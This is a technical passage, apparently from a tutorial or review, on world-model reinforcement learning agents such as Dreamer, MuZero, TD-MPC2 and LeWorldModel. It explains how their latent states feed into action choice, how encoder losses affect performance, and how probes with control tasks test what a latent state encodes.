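### Training the policy on imagined rollouts

Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller for a second game, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs, entirely inside rollouts from the recurrent network, and then transferred it to the real game. Dreamer makes this its standard way of learning. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of the agent. Its latent state consists of a deterministic memory h and a stochastic part z, which together form what they call a recurrent state-space model:

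hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  (memory update)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)  (posterior)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)  (prior)

The sign ~ means "sampled from". The KL term described earlier compares two distributions: the posterior, which is computed with the new observation, and the prior, which is computed without it. In the ball game, an accurate prior could predict the column but not the flicker. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

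An imagined rollout starts from the latent state of a real observation in the agent's stored experience. The actor samples an action, f computes the next h, and the prior supplies the next z, since there is no observation for the posterior to use. The reward predictor then gives a reward and the cycle repeats, up to a horizon of 16 steps. To account for what comes after that, the critic estimates the value vₜ of each imagined state. Dreamer combines predicted rewards and values into an estimated return Rₜ, working backwards from the last state:

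Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T

Here cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and γ is 0.997. (The paper prints vₜ instead of vₜ₊₁, but the recursion should use the value of the next state.) The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the estimate combines one predicted reward with the critic's value for the next state, to 1, where it combines all the rewards to the end of the rollout with the critic's value for the final state.

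The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns by minimising

L = −Σₜ { sg[ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) ] · ln π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + η·H }

where sg is the stop-gradient. Lowering this loss makes an action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. S is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, which keeps the size of the updates similar across games. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and the small weight η = 0.0003 stops the actor from settling on one action too early.

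Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning" when it acts in the real environment. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides this kind of world model into a memory update, an encoder, latent dynamics and a decoder. The agent needs only the first two to act. It computes hₜ, samples zₜ from the posterior and passes both to the actor, without using the prior.

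Dreamer's predictions therefore affect its actions only indirectly. They shaped the actor's weights during training, and learning to predict shaped what the memory h retains. Replacing a trained agent's prior with random numbers would not change any of its actions unless training continued. The agent uses the memory update, however, for both imagining and acting. An experimenter who "edits the latent dynamics" of a recurrent agent therefore has to specify whether they changed the prior or the memory update.

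### MuZero: searching a tree of futures

MuZero, an agent that DeepMind developed for board games and Atari, does use its predictions to choose each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from an encoder and two further networks. The encoder turns the recent observations into a latent state z⁰. The latent dynamics F predict the reward and next latent state for a hypothetical action, and a prediction network M gives a policy p and a value v for any latent state:

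(rᵏ, zᵏ) = F(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = M(zᵏ)

The superscript counts imagined steps. The policy p is called the policy prior because it gives the search an initial estimate of which actions are worth trying. It is unrelated to Dreamer's prior over latent states. Training only requires accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies, so the latent state need not resemble the board or the screen.

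The search builds a tree with z⁰ at its root and one branch for each action. It proceeds in simulations, each of which starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q̄(z, a) + c · p(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a from z, and N(z) is the total over all actions. Q̄ is the average return found so far through that action, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest 1. The second term favours actions with a high policy prior that the search has rarely tried. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly.

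When a simulation reaches an action it has not tried before, MuZero runs F once to get the new latent state and reward, and M once to get that state's policy and value. It combines the new state's value with the discounted rewards along the path, and updates each action's average value on the way back to the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the simulations, the agent chooses among the actions at the root according to how often the search tried them.

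The latent state thus affects MuZero's action both through the policy prior, which M computes directly from z⁰, and through the values that the search finds by rolling z⁰ forward. With only one simulation, the policy network alone selects the move, and fully trained agents still played Atari games well this way. This is partly because MuZero trains the policy network to match the search's visit counts, so the network learns to propose the moves that earlier searches visited most.

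### TD-MPC2: searching over action sequences

A robot's joints can take a continuous range of forces, so a tree with one branch per action would be infinitely wide. TD-MPC2 instead samples whole sequences of actions and scores them. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use five networks: an encoder, latent dynamics F, a reward predictor R, a value predictor Q and a policy prior. By default the agent looks three steps ahead, and the score of a sequence is

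J = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃), where zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, aₖ)

The last term is the terminal value, which stands for all reward after the third step. Without it the agent would ignore any reward further away. In the ball game with γ = 0.9, an agent 20 columns from the middle cannot reach the reward in three pushes, so the three reward terms are zero for every sequence and only the terminal value differs. Three pushes towards the middle give J = 0.9³ × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.135, and three pushes away give 0.9³ × 0.9²² ≈ 0.072.

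The search starts from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. In each round the agent scores 512 sequences, 24 from the policy prior and the rest from the Gaussian. It keeps the best 64 and computes a new mean and spread from them, weighting each sequence in proportion to e^(τJ), where τ controls how strongly the best ones dominate. After six rounds it draws a sequence from the final distribution and carries out only the first action. At the next step it plans again, starting from the old plan moved forward by one step.

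Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) introduced the first version of the agent in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. They explain that a good proposal from the policy stays among the best sequences in this search and pulls the mean towards itself according to its predicted return, while a poor one may drop out and have no influence. The policy takes the latent state as input, as Dreamer's actor does, but the planner can choose a different action.

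### LeWorldModel: planning without reward

*LeWorldModel* has no reward predictor, value estimate or policy. It consists of an encoder and latent dynamics trained on recorded observations and actions. To give it a task, the user supplies an image of the desired outcome, for instance a T-shaped block in its target position. The encoder turns this image into a goal vector z_g, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

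C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the rollout. The search resembles TD-MPC2's. Each round samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost and fits a new Gaussian to them. The planner runs up to 30 rounds on the block-pushing task and 10 on the others. A plan has five parts of five actions each, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before it looks at a new image and plans again. Longer rollouts would let the agent look further ahead, but the prediction errors accumulate from step to step.

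Here, the geometry of the latent state defines the task. Two situations that are close together in latent space count as nearly the same outcome, regardless of how they are related in the world. Kim adds that a latent state used for planning must also stay stable over a rollout.

Content that the actions cannot influence may have no effect on which actions the planner chooses. Suppose one number in the latent state records the brightness of the background, and the dynamics correctly predict that no action changes it. If the goal image is darker than the current one, this number adds the same amount to the cost of every action sequence, so their ranking stays the same. But if the encoder stores only a fixed background, as it did with latent prediction in the moving-dot experiment described earlier, every sequence has the same cost and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

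### Left or right?

Suppose an agent can go left, for a true return of 0.4, or right, for a true return of 0.5. It predicts both returns and takes the action with the higher prediction.

Suppose going left is worth 0.4 to an agent and going right is worth 0.5. If the agent's model overrates only left by 0.2, it predicts 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent goes left and gets 0.1 less than it could have. If the model overrates both by 0.2, it predicts 0.6 and 0.7, and the agent correctly goes right. The second model is less accurate, with an average error of 0.2 compared with 0.1, but it leads to the better decision. If e_L and e_R are the amounts by which a model overrates left and right, the agent goes right as long as e_L − e_R is less than 0.1.

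In the formulas above, planning thus depends on differences between predictions. LeWorldModel only ranks costs, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. In TD-MPC2, adding b to every score multiplies every weight by e^(τb), which cancels when the planner takes the weighted average. MuZero rescales its values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, whether they started as 0.4 and 0.5 or as 0.6 and 0.7.

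In MuZero, the policy prior also affects which action the search tries next, along with the model's predictions. Suppose the prior gives left a probability of 0.9, and after 20 simulations the search has tried left 18 times and right twice. With accurate values, rescaled to 0 for left and 1 for right, left scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √20 / 19 ≈ 0.26 and right scores 1 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √20 / 3 ≈ 1.19, so the next simulation goes right despite the prior. If the model overrates left by 0.2, the rescaled values swap, the scores become 1.26 for left and 0.19 for right, and the next simulation goes left.

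An error cancels only if it is equal for all options, but the reward predictor's error may differ between them. If the predictor overestimates the reward by 0.02 at every step, a branch of MuZero's tree that is two steps deep gains 0.04 while one that is ten steps deep gains about 0.2, so the search favours the deeper branch. TD-MPC2 avoids this problem because all its sequences are equally long. A later section covers experiments on whether the errors of real planners cancel.

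Dreamer's actor also depends on differences between predicted returns, but during training rather than when it chooses an action. Hafner and colleagues note that subtracting a constant from the returns does not change the actor's gradient. An actor trained in a world model that overestimates the returns for both directions by the same amount would still learn to go right, while one trained in a model that overestimates only the return for left would learn to go left. Correcting the model afterwards fixes a planner's next decision, but Dreamer's actor would keep going left until it had trained on corrected rollouts.

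### Policy and planner in one agent

Since a planning agent usually contains a policy as well, researchers can switch the planner off and let the policy act alone. Spieler and Behnke (2026) compare TD-MPC2 with and without its planner in *Dream-MPC*. On a set of simulated control tasks from DeepMind, the average score was 657 with the planner and 367 without it. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 67% with the planner and 38% without it. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) likewise found that TD-MPC2's policy performs poorly by itself on hard tasks such as making a simulated dog or humanoid run. *DPMPC* (2026) explains that the policy in agents of this type is there to guide the planner, and the agent does not execute it directly.

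The size of the gap depends on how the policy learned. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* trains the policy to imitate the planner. When Spieler and Behnke tested such agents on six tasks with image observations, the agents averaged 504 with the planner and 487 without it, and the policy alone did at least as well on three of the tasks. The TD-MPC2 comparison used different tasks, so the contrast is only limited evidence, but it fits the idea that a policy can learn most of what planning contributes. If so, the predictions affect behaviour mainly through training, as they do in Dreamer.

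One can also add a planner to Dreamer. In Spieler and Behnke's version, the actor proposes a few action sequences, the planner improves each one by following the gradient of its predicted return, and the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence. This agent had a higher average score than Dreamer on all four tasks they tried, for instance 298 against 182 on a task where a one-legged robot has to hop, though the averages are fairly uncertain with three training runs per task. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a policy and latent dynamics on a shared encoder, so a single model can either carry out the policy's actions directly or first use the latent dynamics to evaluate a sample of them. The encoder and the training therefore don't determine the route from latent state to action, and anyone who runs an experiment on such an agent has to state which mode it was in.

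### What would an edit change?

The table shows what could happen if someone edited a trained agent whose weights were otherwise frozen. The third column covers overwriting the latent state just before the agent chooses an action, and the fourth covers altering the latent dynamics without editing the latent state.

| Agent | What computes the action | Edit to the latent state | Edit to the latent dynamics |
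|---|---|---|---|
| World Models | linear controller | action shifts by W times the edit | forecast layer: no effect; memory update: later actions can change |
| Dreamer | trained actor | action probabilities can change at once | prior: no effect without further training; memory update: later actions can change |
| MuZero | tree search | policy prior and all predicted branches can change | policy prior at the root stays the same; predicted branches can change at once |
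| TD-MPC2 | search over action sequences | policy's proposals and all scores can change | policy's first proposed action stays the same; scores can change at once |
| LeWorldModel | search for the smallest distance to the goal | all predicted end points can change | all predicted end points can change at once |

Each entry lists only what an edit to the latent state can change, because an edit may not affect the action. In a planner, for example, an edit can raise every predicted return by the same amount, which would clearly change the agent's value estimates but not its choice.

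The agents also differ in how long an edit lasts. In World Models and Dreamer, the edited state feeds into the next memory vector, so its influence can persist. MuZero and TD-MPC2 compute a new latent state from their observations at every step, so the edited vector is discarded after one action. The edit can still affect later actions, because TD-MPC2 starts its next search from the previous plan, and MuZero's Atari encoder takes in the last 32 frames and actions, including any action the edit caused.

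In LeWorldModel, a single edit to the latent state at planning time can alter all 25 actions the agent takes before it encodes another image. Researchers can also edit the goal vector z_g. Changing the part of z_g that carries the block's position should make the agent push the block somewhere else, without altering its record of the block's current position.

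## Does training the encoder differently change how the agent behaves?

Researchers can test whether the latent state matters by training agents whose encoders learn from different losses and comparing their performance. The differences are often large, but changing the loss alters more than the contents of the latent state, so their cause can be hard to identify.

### Learned and random features in car racing

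In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent did far better when its controller also received the recurrent network's memory h as input. That network had learned to predict the next z, so prediction was a natural explanation for the gain.

A replication of Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment left the recurrent network at its random initial weights, and the controller did just as well. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving, but even a random recurrent network mixes successive frames into its memory, which seems to give the controller enough information about motion. *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (Chang and Futagami, 2019) made the encoder random too and trained only the linear controller.

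| Encoder | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| trained | none | 632 |
| trained | trained | 906 (860 in the replication) |
| trained | random | 870 (replication) |
| random | none | 864 |
| random | random | 901 |

The random encoder alone beat the trained one, but it produced 512 numbers per frame instead of 32. The controller of the fully random agent also had 3,075 weights to tune, compared with 867 in the original. Random features are not always enough. Chang and Futagami cite an earlier agent with a random encoder and memory that scored below 200 on the same game.

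### Adding an autoencoder to a model-free agent

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate without a world model. They used six simulated control tasks from DeepMind, with ten seeds for each. On a walking task, the agent scored 974 when it received the robot's true joint positions and velocities, but only 33 when it had to learn from images. The gap was smaller on other tasks, such as swinging up a pole, where the scores were 860 and 758.

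The researchers tried to close this gap by first training a variational autoencoder on frames from a random policy and freezing it while the agent learned. The agent did better when they updated the autoencoder during training, and better still when they updated it more often, but it still did worse than the agent that received the true state. They then let the actor's and critic's losses train the encoder as well, which made learning unstable.

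They traced the instability to the random sampling in the variational autoencoder and to the actor's gradient. Because the actor and critic shared an encoder, each update to the actor also shifted the value estimates that the actor was learning from. Their final agent, SAC+AE, uses an autoencoder without sampling and blocks the actor's gradient from reaching the shared encoder. It matched the best world-model agents of the time on these tasks. All these versions trained the encoder to rebuild images, so much of the difference between them came from how the gradients reached the encoder.

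Yarats and colleagues also trained the encoder to predict the true physical state instead of the image. The physical state is close to ideal information for control, but predicting it helped less than they expected, and it made the agent perform worse on a ball-catching task. They suggest that the state contains too few numbers to provide a strong enough error signal for training a large image encoder. If so, part of the benefit of reconstructing images comes from the amount of training signal, not from any particular content in the latent state.

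### Irrelevant backgrounds

The control tasks have plain backgrounds, so almost everything that changes in the image matters to the task. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), Zhang, McAllister and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds with moving coloured circles or natural video. They compared an encoder trained with a bisimulation loss to encoders of the same architecture trained with a reconstruction or contrastive loss, using ten seeds for each.

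SLAC, an earlier agent that learns by reconstruction, generally did best on plain backgrounds. With video behind the robot, the bisimulation agent did much better than all the others. An agent trained with the circles could also handle video without further training. *JEPA-Bisim*, a world model from 2026, also uses a bisimulation loss in planning to suppress irrelevant visual features.

Reconstruction can work even when the background moves. When Yarats and colleagues added bouncing balls to the background, SAC+AE still performed well, while SLAC and another agent that forecasts future observations did much worse. SAC+AE only has to reconstruct the current frames, whereas the other two also have to predict where the balls will go.

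Zhang and colleagues also compared agents in a driving simulator, using three seeds, and the encoder's loss was associated with differences in driving style as well as score. The bisimulation agent drove 179 metres on average before the episode ended, compared with 123 for an agent without a representation loss and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and latent states. The bisimulation agent also steered less, using 7.3% of the available range on average, compared with 16.6% for the agent without a representation loss and 10.4% for DeepMDP. However, it crashed harder than DeepMDP, with an average impact of 2,673 against 1,958.

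### Small but important details

An encoder can also discard too much. Many world models store the scene in discrete variables, each of which can take only a limited number of values. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) argues that this may lose details that should change an agent's action, such as a distant traffic light. The paper's agent, DIAMOND, predicts the next image directly by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

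They tested DIAMOND on 26 Atari games with five seeds, allowing it 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 1.46, a record at the time for agents that learn entirely inside a world model. In Breakout, where the player must follow a tiny ball, it scored 132.5 while Dreamer scored 31. But it did much worse than Dreamer in some other games, such as Bank Heist, where it scored 19.7 and Dreamer scored 649.

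The average also depends heavily on a few games, with Boxing and Breakout contributing 0.45 of the 1.46. The interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.64. DIAMOND's policy also has its own image encoder and memory, and takes generated images as input instead of the world model's latent state. The difference between DIAMOND's and Dreamer's scores therefore reflects their whole designs and can't isolate the effect of discrete codes.

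In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) made a narrower change. They removed Dreamer's decoder and trained the latent state to match an embedding of the current frame, with a penalty for redundant features. They left the actor and critic unchanged. With five seeds per task, the agent performed about as well as Dreamer on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and it trained 1.59 times faster than their own implementation of Dreamer.

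They then shrank the important objects in five of the control tasks, for example reducing a ball to a twelfth its original size. R2-Dreamer was clearly ahead on these modified tasks. This is what we would expect from the earlier ball game, since a decoder gains little from getting a few pixels right. To see which parts of the image the policy responded to, the researchers hid one part at a time. In a reaching task, R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the target, while other agents' responses were more spread out. They showed this for only two starting scenes, but the result connects the policy to a specific object, which a score cannot do.

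### Predicting instead of reconstructing

Matching the current frame may not be enough when the agent has to remember things it can no longer see. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* tested NE-Dreamer, an agent that predicts the embedding of the next frame, on four navigation tasks in three-dimensional rooms. Every world-model agent had 12 million parameters, 50 million environment steps and five seeds. NE-Dreamer earned much higher returns than Dreamer and R2-Dreamer.

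NE-Dreamer also contains a transformer that the other agents lack. To test whether this extra network explained the gain, the researchers kept it but trained it to match the current frame instead of the next one. Nearly all of the gain disappeared. Removing the transformer also sharply reduced performance, so performance depended on both the network and the prediction target. On the standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer only matched the other agents.

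Hauri and Zenke tested their version, Dreamer-CDP, on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. An agent scores higher by unlocking many different achievements, especially rare ones. The table gives averages over seven runs, and the figure for Dreamer comes from published results.

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, with image reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
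| Dreamer-CDP, reward predictor does not train the latent state | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL losses between posterior and prior | 6.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without embedding prediction | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Dreamer earned more total reward (11.7 vs. 9.8). Dreamer-CDP also used different learning rates and far fewer training updates per environment step. The last three rows are better evidence about the objective because they modify a single agent. They show that Dreamer-CDP needed to predict embeddings, but it also needed the KL losses.

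Some replacements for reconstruction work better than others. *MuDreamer* (2024) trains its latent state by predicting rewards, values, past actions and whether the episode continues. It scored only 7.3% in Hauri and Zenke's test. They suggest that actions in Crafter give the encoder relatively little to learn from.

### What the actor and critic each keep

Soft actor-critic and the Dreamer agents train both an actor and a critic, which may need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares agents whose actor and critic have separate encoders with agents whose actor and critic share one. The table shows how four kinds of information changed in agents trained on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

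| Information in the latent state | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| which action links two successive latent states | +23% | −48% |
| whether two latent states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, so two latent states are enough. The critic also needs information about the parts still to come, because they affect the expected return. An actor that can identify the training level may rely on rules that work only there, such as rejecting every triangle in level 1. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss of performance in new levels. This limit grows with the square root of the information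 the actor's latent state holds about the level.

The critic's encoder can affect behaviour even when the actor doesn't use it, because the critic helps train the actor, which then collects the data for the next round of training. Garcin and colleagues found that some extra training objectives made the critic's predictions more accurate but could prevent the actor from reaching the best policy.

### When reward does not teach the state

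An agent can do badly because its latent state lacks information the task requires, or because its policy makes poor use of the information the state contains. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, separates these two cases using small artificial tasks with a known hidden state. In one task, the agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward of 1 if the full sequence contains an even number of 1s. To do well, it has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even.

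For each task, Allchin calculated the best achievable success rate and used a probe to check whether the agent's network encoded the hidden state. A recurrent network of the same kind learned the state perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so the network had enough capacity. When the network learned from reward alone, the results depended on the algorithm. On the odd-or-even task, a weak algorithm did no better than random play, and the probe's accuracy was at chance even after five times as much training. A stronger algorithm learned part of the state and earned more reward.

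Allchin calls an agent's failure to encode the state a perception gap. For example, one task, based on the check digit in barcodes, requires the agent to track 20 possible states. A probe trained to read the state beat the simplest guess by only 3 percentage points, and the agent's reward was far below the best possible. In a planning gap, a probe can read the state but the agent still does badly. For example, when the goal was to end the sequence with 1000, the probe beat the simplest guess by 62 percentage points, but the agent's success rate was only 41% of the best possible.

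Perception gaps were common in tasks where no symbol makes the agent's earlier history irrelevant. Of 103 randomly generated tasks of this kind, 86 had a perception gap, compared with 20 of 50 others. This may be because random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In the odd-or-even task, a single later random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, unless the agent responds to it. If half the symbols are random, the chance that none of the next ten is random is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that hasn't yet learned to track the count therefore gets almost no feedback that would teach it to do so.

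Agents rarely did well without encoding the state. They reached at least 85% of the best possible success rate in only 2 of the 106 tasks with perception gaps. But agents didn't always use the state even when it could be decoded. In a similar task where the sequence had to end with 101, Allchin edited the decoded state in agents from five seeds. The edits changed the preferred action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases. Random edits of the same size produced that action in 4% to 7% of cases, and in two of the five agents the targeted edits worked no better than random ones. The agents differed only in their seeds, so the training objective alone doesn't determine whether a policy uses the information.

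### What a higher score can and cannot show

If changing only the encoder's loss reliably raises an agent's score, representation learning affected the finished agent. The score doesn't show how, because the new loss may also have changed the gradients, the size of the network or the experience the agent collected.

Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. Yarats and colleagues varied the number and width of the encoder's layers and found only a limited effect on performance, so capacity probably mattered little in their tasks. To control for experience, they saved all the data one SAC+AE agent had collected and trained two new agents on it, one from images and the other from the true physical state. The agent that learned from images did better, although the true state gives better results when each agent collects its own experience. The researchers suggest that the saved data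 suited the image-based agent because another image-based agent had collected it.

Changes to what the agent observes can also be mistaken for effects of the loss. In a harder counting task, Allchin added a signal that revealed the hidden state 10% of the time, along with a loss for predicting that signal. The agent reached 93% of the best possible success rate with both and 90% with the signal alone, so most of its success did not depend on the loss. The loss helped more on much longer sequences, raising success from 61% to 80%.

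Freezing the encoder removes another explanation, since training the policy can no longer change the latent state. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on a walking task, froze it, and found that new policies could use it to learn standing and running. The frozen latent state must therefore have contained enough information for those tasks. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the encoder's training data may have been too limited. The first autoencoder that Yarats and colleagues froze had learned only from random behaviour, which may never have included the robot walking properly. Also, if two policies with different frozen encoders each collect their own experience, they will still train on different data.

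Stopping a loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder shows how much that loss contributes by training the encoder directly. When Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor from training the latent state, the score fell only from 16.2% to 12.7%, so most of what made the latent state useful came from the other losses. Reward still influenced the encoder indirectly, because it trained the actor, whose actions produced the encoder's training data.

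A stricter comparison would use two frozen encoders with outputs of the same size, identical policy networks and the same fixed data. Even this would not show which information led to a particular action. In the ball game, suppose one encoder stores only the flicker, while another stores the ball's column and row. The second would support a much better policy, but the row would contribute nothing, because the agent only has to move the ball left or right.

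Equal scores can also be misleading. In the earlier example of the door and the coloured wall, the original agent might have used the door's side for every decision, yet an agent retrained with an encoder that omits the door's side could score just as well by following the wall colour.

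## What can be read out of a latent state, and why does that not prove it is used?

An agent's score doesn't reveal what its latent state contains, so researchers use probes to find out. In game-playing agents, probes have decoded properties ranging from the position of a ball to the threat of checkmate. But training a probe does not involve the policy, so a successful probe does not show whether the agent acts on the information it decodes.

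### How to train a probe

The experimenter freezes the agent's weights and runs it for many episodes. At each step they record the latent state z together with the true value y of some property, such as the ball's column. This is easy in a simulated environment, because the program that runs the game already stores the true values. The probe is usually a linear function of the latent state:

ŷ = w · z + b

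Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared difference between ŷ and y. For a yes-or-no property, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Many researchers also fit a small neural network to the same data, in case the latent state encodes the property nonlinearly. In both cases, training changes the probe but not the encoder.

The experimenter then tests the probe on new episodes. Splitting the data by frame instead would be a mistake, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a probe that had memorised one would get the next one right too. A common score for numerical properties is

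R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A negative score means that the probe did worse than the average would have done.

A probe's score measures how easily a simple reader can extract a property, and training can change that. A high score does not mean that the network has created information, since nothing it computes from an observation can contain more information than the observation did. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

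### What the controls rule out

One control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. In the ball game from earlier, a linear probe can give each pixel the weight (column − 32.5)/4, with columns numbered from 1 to 64. These weights add up to zero, so the background and the flicker cancel out. The weights of the ball's four pixels add up to exactly its distance from the middle position, negative on the left and positive on the right, so the probe has an R² of 1 on the raw image. A perfect score on the latent state would therefore show that the encoder kept the information about the ball, but not that it had computed anything new. For a recurrent agent, a fair comparison requires giving the raw-observation probe the earlier observations too.

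A second control is an untrained network of the same design. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this control matters. The team used the source code of 22 Atari games to label 308 variables in the console's memory, such as the player's position or the time left. They then trained encoders on game frames by several methods, froze them and fitted a linear classifier for each variable, using 35,000 frames to train the classifiers and 10,000 to test them. The frames come from random play. The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

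| Encoder | All variables | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| none (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| the paper's contrastive method | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| trained directly on the labels | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The untrained network did slightly better than the variational autoencoder. A convolutional network preserves much of an image's layout even with random weights, so a probe can recover a lot from an untrained one. The low scores for small objects fit the earlier calculation that reconstruction gains little from a few pixels. Contrastive learning had a different weakness. In Boxing, one standard contrastive encoder scored 0.79 on the on-screen clock but only 0.19 on the player's horizontal position, presumably because the clock was enough to match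 neighbouring frames. None of these encoders was connected to a policy, so the benchmark measures what is decodable in networks that make no decisions.

The third control is to shuffle the labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new data, and if it does better, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a stricter version for language models. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

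On real parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's two accuracies, so it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. The hidden-layer probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its accuracy on real parts of speech is weak evidence of how the language model organises grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy on the real task.

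For an agent, one could assign each training room a random door side and train a probe on those labels. If the probe learned the random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real labels might come from recognising individual rooms.

Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task is a poor match for real language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the representation itself.

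It seems best to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell successful from failed states along a language model's chain of reasoning. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat this control. Time could be a similar shortcut in games, for example when a probe predicts a score that only rises.

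### Balls and paddles in two world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied all three controls to two world models, DIAMOND and IRIS, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise. IRIS, from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), turns each image into a 4 by 4 grid of discrete codes, or tokens, and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and used the memory labels from Anand and colleagues as the true values. The table gives R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

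| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, small network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

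We can learn nothing about training from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, because the raw pixels do just as well. The results for the ball are more informative, because both models make its position much easier to read than it is in the pixels. In Pong, which has no bricks, the linear scores for the ball reach 0.97 and 0.98. In IRIS, most of this improvement comes from the image encoder, which already gives a score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

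The size of the gap is less certain. An R² of −1.31 means the probe fitted noise in its training data, and a more constrained probe might have done better on the pixels. The result for the untrained model is also puzzling, because the probe could not even find the paddle in it, whereas Anand and colleagues read a good deal from untrained networks.

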